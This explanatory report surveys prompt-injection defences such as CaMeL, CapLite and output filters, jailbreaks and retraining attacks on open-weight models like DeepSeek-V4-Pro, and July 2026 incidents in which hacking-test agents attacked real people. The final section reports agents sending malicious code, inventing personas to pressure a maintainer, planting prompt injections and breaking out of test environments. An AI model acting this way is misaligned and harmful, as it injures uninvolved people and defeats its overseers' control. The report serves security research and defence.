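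In March 2026, a researcher at Koi Security described ShadowPrompt, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for the Chrome browser. If a user merely visited a malicious web page, the page could feed instructions to Claude and take the user's data. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* cites it as a flaw that better prompts can't fix, but doesn't mention whether anybody exploited it.

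### Instructions and data in one stream

Copilot could act on the email because the model received the employee's question and the email as one run of text. A similar problem occurs with databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text and sends the text separately, so the database never interprets it as a command.

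Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls that he chose the term "prompt injection" because SQL injection also comes from joining trusted and untrusted text. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now considers the comparison dangerous. David C, one of the agency's technical directors, set out the argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

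David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. A database can handle commands and values separately, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to give it less authority, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction between data and instructions. David C concludes there is a good chance prompt injection "will never be properly mitigated in the same way".

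He worries that developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query may build systems that are safe only if one exists. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when most websites already depended on databases, and developers adopted better habits only after a decade of breaches. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the older confused deputy problem, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of a successful attack and the damage it does. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

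OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams. By December 2025, the company's own automated attacker had found an email that made the agent in its Atlas browser send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI still expects to make attacks rarer and more expensive by finding them before attackers do and training the agent to resist them.

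OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) puts more weight on the system around the model, and aims to design agents "so that the impact of manipulation is constrained, even if it succeeds". OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on one another, and that filters seldom catch them because they are as hard to recognise as a lie. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such tricks better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

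The NCSC's argument applies to models as developers build them now, so "never" may be too strong for such a young technology. But even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly wouldn't solve the whole problem. Someone who tells an agent to deal with the morning's email wants it to do what some of those emails ask, so the agent can't reject every instruction in them. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had left open. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user had named no action and deferred to the content than when the user had specified the action.

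### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

If nobody can be sure of preventing the deception, the system around the model has to limit what a deceived model can do. In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that puts private data at risk of leaking: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot had all three. Removing any one would stop an attack like EchoLeak, because there would be nothing to steal, the attacker couldn't reach the model, or the stolen data couldn't get out. But an assistant that handles email needs all three to do its job.

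Finding every way data can leave the system is also harder than it sounds. Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, but it could leak data by displaying an answer. Blocking unknown destinations doesn't help much if the agent is allowed to send email, because a planted instruction can get the agent to put the data into a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

Stealing data requires all three conditions, but an attacker who wants to do other damage needs fewer. Untrusted content and a tool with serious consequences were enough to produce the resignation letter, which revealed nothing private. They would also be enough to cause an unwanted payment or the deletion of a folder.

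OpenAI uses a more general version of the idea. It looks for sources, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and sinks, which are abilities that become dangerous in the wrong circumstances, and tries to put a check between them. One such check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, looks for cases in which the agent would send something it learnt in the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. OpenAI describes its aim as a narrow guarantee that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web addresses it fetches. The pages themselves may still be misleading or malicious.

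David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a simple rule that came out of an online discussion. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files until it had finished. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that collects several similar designs. These designs all make the agent safer by stopping it from doing arbitrary tasks.

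### One email task in CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Willison explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker wrote that email and hid in it a false address for Bob and an order to forward the whole inbox.

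The planning model receives the request and the list of tools, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text under a name, with a tag recording that it came from an untrusted source. It then passes the text to a second model, the quarantined reader, which has no tools and must return text in the form of an email address. The order to forward the inbox fails because the reader can't forward anything, the planner never receives the order, and the program has no step for it.

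The reader may well still return the false address. In Willison's original design, the program would then have written to the attacker. A leaked meeting reminder may not matter much, but the same trick works when the user has asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document. CaMeL's main addition is that the interpreter tracks where every value came from. The address came from the email, so it gets the same untrusted tag.

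Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy written in code. In this example, the policy lets the program fetch email at any time but send email only to a trusted recipient. The reminder goes out if the address is among the user's known contacts; otherwise, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

The tag depends on where the address came from, not on whether it is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a version of this example in which the reader ignores the planted instruction and returns the correct address, which still counts as untrusted. So a user who writes to many new people will have to approve many harmless messages.

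CaMeL also leaves the attacker some influence over text. An email could give the wrong time for a meeting, and a summary of it would repeat the error. Debenedetti and colleagues say in their CaMeL paper that prompt injections are not yet solved.

### What CaMeL costs

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for confirmation every few minutes tend to approve everything. Willison, who likes the design, admits that he finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades of working on application security.

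CaMeL also completes fewer tasks, but how many fewer depends heavily on the model. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), published results on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces described earlier, show almost no successful attacks and comparable task performance. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough for a personal computer. They compared it with Progent, in which the agent's model writes a list of permitted actions for each task, and with their own design, CapLite.

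| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL reduced successful attacks by more than 99 per cent, and 17 of the 20 that remained were on a single model. But it lost more than half of the ordinary tasks, much of that because small models are bad at writing the program it requires. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15 per cent of runs ended without a working program, and on IBM's Granite 4.2 the figure was 68 per cent. Each failure led to another attempt, which is one reason CaMeL used extra tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

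Stronger models should do better, since they have improved at planning and programming. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models and found that the drop in completed tasks tended to shrink as the models got more capable, and was modest for the best. So the 24.9 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a large company would lose by using CaMeL with a leading model, although it matters to anyone who wants a private agent on their own machine.

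The results for Progent show that moving enforcement into code isn't sufficient if the model decides what the code enforces. Progent's software applied the permission lists faithfully, but the models wrote lists that let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Larger models in the same family did worse here. The attack success rate rose from 3.0 per cent on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2 per cent on the largest, because the larger ones followed planted instructions more often and their lists didn't make up for it. (In tests by Ma and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Progent held up well even when the attacker adapted, so the choice of model clearly matters.)

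In CapLite, fixed code derives the rules from the tool descriptions. The model has to commit to every action before it reads any untrusted text, and the code then permits an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or object exactly. Planted text therefore can't add an action or redirect one, but it can still change the wording of a message. Xu and colleagues left 20 test cases out of the security count because the attacker's goal in them was only to insert a sentence into the answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent. The exact-match rule also means that if the user gives Bob's name but not his address, CapLite has to ask before it can write to him.

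### A filter that knows the secrets

Ordinary code can also check the model's answer before anyone receives it. In April 2026, researchers at Swept AI, which sells AI testing, and the University of Michigan compared nine configurations under more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, while a filter on the output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were typed by a user rather than planted in a document, but they tested the same principle.

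The researchers put three secrets, such as an access token, into the system prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model attacked it in rounds of ten attempts and reworked its best attempts after each round. Screening the user's messages failed in round 39, and written rules against revealing credentials failed in round 49. Telling the model that the system prompt outranks the user worked until round 247, and repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt worked until round 277. Most of these defences had looked fairly strong after 25 rounds. The attacker would obtain almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything in a single round.

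When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the system prompt, but none extracted a secret. The combination did far better than any of the defences in it. This doesn't quite fit the conclusion that defences relying on the model always break, though a secret might have leaked in a longer test.

The filter's perfect score is better read as "no verbatim leaks" than as "no leaks". The filter blocked any answer that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only if the answer contained the exact text of a secret, the assistant's name or seven consecutive words of the system prompt. The filter therefore blocked almost everything the program could have counted. An answer that gave the token in a simple code or paraphrased the instructions would have passed the filter and not been counted as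 a leak, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

Such a filter depends on somebody listing in advance exactly what must not get out. This works for passwords and access tokens, although the researchers' other advice, to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether, is better. It works much less well for an assistant like Copilot, because nobody can list every sensitive sentence in a company's files, and the employee who asked the question is supposed to see the answer. A sentence that is safe to show the employee becomes a leak if it is sent to an attacker's server, so the check has to cover where the data is going as well as what it is.

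A check written in code can still be incomplete. Going by Reddy and Gujral's description, the filter that removed links from Copilot's answers didn't depend on the model's judgement either, but it failed because its designers hadn't covered every way of writing a link. The browser rule worked as written, but its approved list included a service that would contact any server.

### A proved limit and a measured one

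Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, published in July, separates what a designer can prove about such a system from what they can only measure. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on, whatever it claims about itself. Call the operator's instructions 4, the user's request 3, retrieved documents 2 and web pages 1. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest of their levels:

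level(result) = min(level(input 1), level(input 2), ...)

A monitor, written in ordinary code, allows an action only if all the inputs controlling it reach a set threshold. If the threshold is 3 and a proposal to send an email comes from a web page, the proposal has level 1 and the monitor blocks it. Passing the proposal through a summary or another model doesn't help the attacker, because the result's level can't be higher than the lowest level among its inputs.

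Since there are only a few levels, a program can check every combination. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 and found none in which an untrusted input authorised an action or changed the system's task. The proof then extends this result to any number of inputs. It doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is or which model the system uses.

Shkolnikov tries to protect what the model writes by having the model strip commands out of untrusted text before using it, and by labelling each source with its trust level. On new test cases, this raised the share of attacks resisted from 27 to 94 per cent. A cruder check, which counted any answer containing the attacker's chosen word as a failure, gave 85 per cent. When attackers adapted, the system resisted 87 per cent of attacks. In one failure, it was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but followed a planted instruction to write a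 haiku.

The claim about actions is much better supported than the 87 per cent figure. The adaptive attackers made 12 attempts to trigger an action, and all failed. That alone would be weak evidence, because an attack that works 22 per cent of the time would fail 12 times in a row about once in 20 (0.78^12). The proof makes the claim convincing. The 87 per cent figure has no such proof, and with 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, the true rate for those attacks could be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent. A better attacker might push it lower.

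Shkolnikov, the sole author, tested the design on one fairly small model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, and measured little loss of quality on tasks that were mostly questions about short texts. But an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount and the account from a document it received, and a rule that lets no document control an action would stop it from paying unless the user confirmed the details. We don't know how much such an agent could still do under this design. The proof also doesn't cover cases where a person reads a false answer and acts on it.

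CaMeL's proof depends on assumptions, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found a common arrangement that breaks one of them. They connected three agents, each running CaMeL on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent received a request to send Julie a summary of all job applicants, and it got the records from a database agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, which both agents correctly treated as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put a summary of the records into its written instructions to a messaging agent, whose planner treats such instructions as the user's own words. The messaging agent wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

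The three agents had no policy on who could receive email. A list of approved addresses might have stopped the message, but a policy that trusts any address in the user's request probably wouldn't have, because the outsider's address had arrived as part of such a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the problem affects every system in which agents call one another in this way and some tool returns untrusted text. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the tags are kept when one agent calls another.

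They then compared the versions on simulated tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately, and never with the separate channels. A tester who saw only these rates could easily have missed that the guarantee no longer held when each agent ran CaMeL separately.

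## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: a model whose weights anyone can download

CaMeL's interpreter, an output filter and an account ban protect people only while whoever runs the model keeps them in place, so an attacker who runs the model can leave them out. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an open-weight model, which lets anyone run it without these protections. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report on Chinese models, that businesses across the American economy already use such models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

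### What the attacker gains by holding the model

No provider monitors a downloaded copy. Its only safeguard is its refusal training, which an attacker can remove with a fairly small amount of further training.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, measures how much this releases. It scores a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of hazardous biology questions that a model answers correctly in a multiple-choice test, compliance is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer, and the model's score is the two multiplied together. A model that knows 80 per cent of the answers but complies with 5 per cent of requests would score 4 per cent. If retraining raised its compliance to 95 per cent, it would score 76 per cent. The same retraining would take a weaker model that knows 40 per cent of the answers from 2 to 38 per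 cent, so refusal training holds back more in a more capable model. FAR.AI found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Those models are old, and a multiple-choice test measures knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

A developer that learns of a weakness can publish a repaired version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker will keep the old version, though honest users may switch if they hear about the new one.

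### One attack text for every request

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's attempt to break V4-Pro's safeguards. The team sent the model requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The team then tried three kinds of jailbreak, and each worked on at least 98 per cent of requests in every field.

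One of the three was a fixed text posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. The team estimated 45 and 150 minutes for the other two. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues don't say how many requests they sent or how they judged the answers, but with results this close to 100 per cent, neither detail is likely to change the overall conclusion. They conclude that DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known flaw between two versions, and that one shared text allows misuse indefinitely because nobody can patch released copies.

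The second conclusion is true, but the test doesn't really support it. The team attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where DeepSeek could add a filter at any time. People who have the weights have less need of a jailbreak because they can retrain the model. The result matters most for attackers who can't run the model themselves. V4-Pro is large enough that CAISI used data-centre processors to run it, so a novice would probably use a hosted copy, and the team jailbroke DeepSeek's hosted copy with a text from social media.

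### Earlier tests of open-weight models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three older DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Among the underlying results, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

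Openness can't fully explain these large gaps, because one of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has also released.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how much open models differ. The researchers sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, then attacked the models through whole conversations.

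| Model | Single prompts succeed | Conversations succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15% | 26% |

Cisco sells protection against such attacks. It ran the tests with its own product and says the findings should inform readers of "the value of professional AI security solutions". A language model judged the answers, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may have erred in both directions. They also describe conversations as 2 to 10 times as effective as single prompts, although their own figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5. Cisco's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the overall level of the rates than the order of the models, since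 it had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Mistral. (Gemma's low rate may owe something to its size. A model with a billion parameters may simply be bad at doing what an attacker asks.)

In Cisco's later tests of closed models, attacks through conversation succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 73 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for four of the open models in the table. The two sets of tests may not match exactly, but making a model's weights public doesn't seem in itself to make the model more vulnerable to these attacks.

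### Why comparisons with closed models need care

Suppose two models each let through 40 per cent of a set of attacks. One is closed, and its provider adds a filter that catches nine in ten of those, so a tester measures 4 per cent. The other is open, and the tester runs it without a filter and measures 40 per cent. A company that hosted the open model behind a similar filter might also get 4 per cent, while a criminal who retrained it could get close to 100. The relevant rate for the open model therefore depends on who is running it.

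In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the security of closed American models with their outer filters on, as the public gets them. But it ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added filters, to match what someone would get by downloading them. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' hosted services might give different results, especially on security. Its set-up is right for testing what a downloaded copy will do, but less helpful to a company choosing between two hosted services.

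GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did better than the earlier DeepSeek results might suggest. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, though attacks that an automated system tailored to each model succeeded sooner against it than against the closed models. It also refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits in ten tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. CAISI also points out that this resistance does not stop someone who hosts the model and removes its refusals.

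Closed models can have a similar weakness if the provider lets customers retrain them. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining removed the guardrails of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku as easily as those of DeepSeek-R1. However, the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data or stop selling the service.

### The weakest model that can do the job

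An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. FAR.AI made this argument when it launched its leaderboard: in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it says that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach. Let c_i be the capability of model i and k_i the cost of getting it to help. For a task that needs capability c*, the attacker pays

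min k_i, over all models with c_i ≥ c*

According to FAR.AI's figures, a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and would probably cost more than $14,000 on Claude Fable 5, if one exists. An attacker whose task either model can do needs to spend only $58, and that minimum would not change even if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as hard to break. An open-weight model lowers the minimum further and permanently, because nobody can later raise the cost of using a copy that has already been released. Attackers' access to such alternatives is also why the severity scales for jailbreaks count only the gain over tools that attackers already have.

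The formula assumes that attackers know which models are available and will compare them, but some won't. An angry teenager may give up when the chatbot on his phone refuses, and safeguards on popular products probably stop many people like him. FAR.AI acknowledges this and adds that someone who tries model after model may attract enough attention to get caught. But nobody will notice the attempts of a person working on their own copy of a model. So the argument is strongest for the patient, well-informed attackers whom developers worry about most.

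It also doesn't cover tasks that only one model can do. For those tasks, the minimum is that model's cost, and its safeguards matter a great deal until another model can do them too.

### How long a closed model's safeguards matter

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures this delay for hacking. It matches each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released between January and September 2025, though other measurements of the lag differ.

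| Open model | What the test covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Simulated company network (AISI) | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | About 8 months |
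| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |

The headline range applies to GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking, so V4-Pro's lag behind the best models there must be longer than seven months. DeepSeek's estimate of two months deserves the least weight, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, on which V4-Pro did much worse.

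By AISI's measure, Opus 4.6's safeguards kept its skill at short hacking tasks out of reach for about four months, from February 2026 until anyone could download a model that matched it. AISI met few obstacles in the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more tries got past that. At list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs only help if failures are random, though, and not if the model always stalls at the same step.

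The lag may not stay at a few months. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A joint test by AISI and CAISI that summer suggests the jump had opened a real gap. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 32.2 per cent on a benchmark of exploit development, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 cases. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

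The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders can use it. In software, they can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equal tool, provided that people install the fixes. Biology has no equivalent of a patch that takes a few weeks to write, so the same delay probably helps less there. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other fields.

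Chinese open models seem somewhat more capable of causing damage than Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* suggests. The opinion piece, published in July, argues that these models don't appear capable of much damage so far, that enforcing a ban would be futile, and that people should prepare for stronger ones. But Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated network in one run out of ten, and its safeguards didn't get in the way. AISI judged that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it a foothold and told it to. The simulated network had no defenders, but many small companies have hardly any either.

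### Why people want open weights anyway

Companies that run a model on their own machines send no data to a provider. This matters most to banks and other regulated firms. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that financial firms increasingly want to do their quantitative work in-house. A provider also can't change or withdraw a downloaded model, so a company with its own copy of V4-Pro can keep using it for as long as it likes. By contrast, customers who had built on Claude Fable 5 lost it overnight in June 2026. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, relied on open-weight models when it fought off an attack in July 2026.

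Supporters also value outside scrutiny, since researchers can look inside an open model, retrain it and publish what they find. The company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and reported that the new model didn't inherit the original's censorship about Uyghur detention camps. Officials also fear that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors, and the House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some security properties. Semafor writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of such backdoors. Open weights make it easier to look for a backdoor, but failing to find one doesn't prove there is none.

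AISI documents the risks of open weights, but it also counts most of these as real benefits, including for its own safety research. The benefits don't answer the weakest-model argument, because the access that lets a bank keep its data on its own systems also lets a criminal use the model unobserved. Open weights are much less of a drawback, though, for a bank that only worries about outsiders hijacking its agent. It can put filters and permission checks around its copy like any other operator, but it should assume that an attacker has practiced on the same model.

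### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Developers could release weights at less risk if refusals were hard to remove. Researchers have tried simulating retraining while they train a model, so that its refusals persist when someone later retrains it. They have also tried to make harmful retraining damage the model's other abilities.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models would have seemed dangerous despite being too damaged to help anyone. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least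 one attack.

It makes sense to judge a defence by its worst result across hundreds of attempts, because someone who holds the weights can make that many attempts in private and keep the most successful. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while in tests by other researchers the best hold out for several hundred. The designers' own tests had been too easy, as they had been for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

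In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past two of these defences without retraining the model, because the dangerous knowledge was still in it. Success rates rose from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. The three researchers also propose an addition to the training, but it lowers the rates by only 10 to 20 per cent.

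Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes test models with 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers filtered dangerous text out of the training data. The strong filter removed about 8 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9 per cent from the final stage. According to the developers, the most tamper-resistant version combines this filter with two later safeguards. TamperBench focused on refusals, so its poor results aren't evidence against filtering.

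Filtering seems the more promising idea, since an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. But these models are far smaller than V4-Pro, and an attacker who has the missing text could presumably give it to the model to read. Filtering would also be hard to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is also needed to write software.

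## Agents that attacked outside systems without being told to

In every case described so far, a person wanted the attack to happen. In July 2026, however, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked outside people and organisations, although nobody had told them to or had planted instructions for them to find. The 19 unauthorised actions mentioned earlier, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), came from one of these July cases.

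### The institute's July test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

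In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. It proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it planted prompt injections for other AI systems to read. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it left.

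The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm as a result, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed a breach of its terms of service.

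Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models did not misbehave in any run, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing nine runs without incident. The nine Mythos runs with misbehaviour weren't independent, since later agents used what an earlier one had left, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

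The public doesn't get the models in this state. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has cyber classifiers, and Anthropic found that these would have blocked three similar incidents in its own tests. AISI's incident matters more for open-weight models, which people can run without external filters.

### Hugging Face and other break-ins

In July, Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, suffered another break-in. According to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the site while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also compromised accounts on other online services. AISI's agents, by contrast, had permission to use the internet.

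Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied its user data in bulk and deleted records.

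An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded that the accounts were real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which attacked outsiders after it was unable to abort its task. Axios reports that OpenAI's models similarly broke into a real website that shared a name with the fictional company in their exercise.

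### Whether the test set-ups were to blame

The testers arguably caused these incidents. They gave agents an offensive task, removed the filters and left an internet connection open, sometimes by mistake. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic took roughly this view at first. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them.

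This explains well how the attacks reached real people, but less convincingly why the agents attacked. In some of AISI's runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI also tested the explanation directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of the worst run up to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They had a model summarise the work so far, as agents routinely do on long tasks, and edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary with simulated tools, so it couldn't harm anyone.

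After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. But it went on attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. (They point out that a real operator would normally put such an order in the prompt, where it might carry more weight.)

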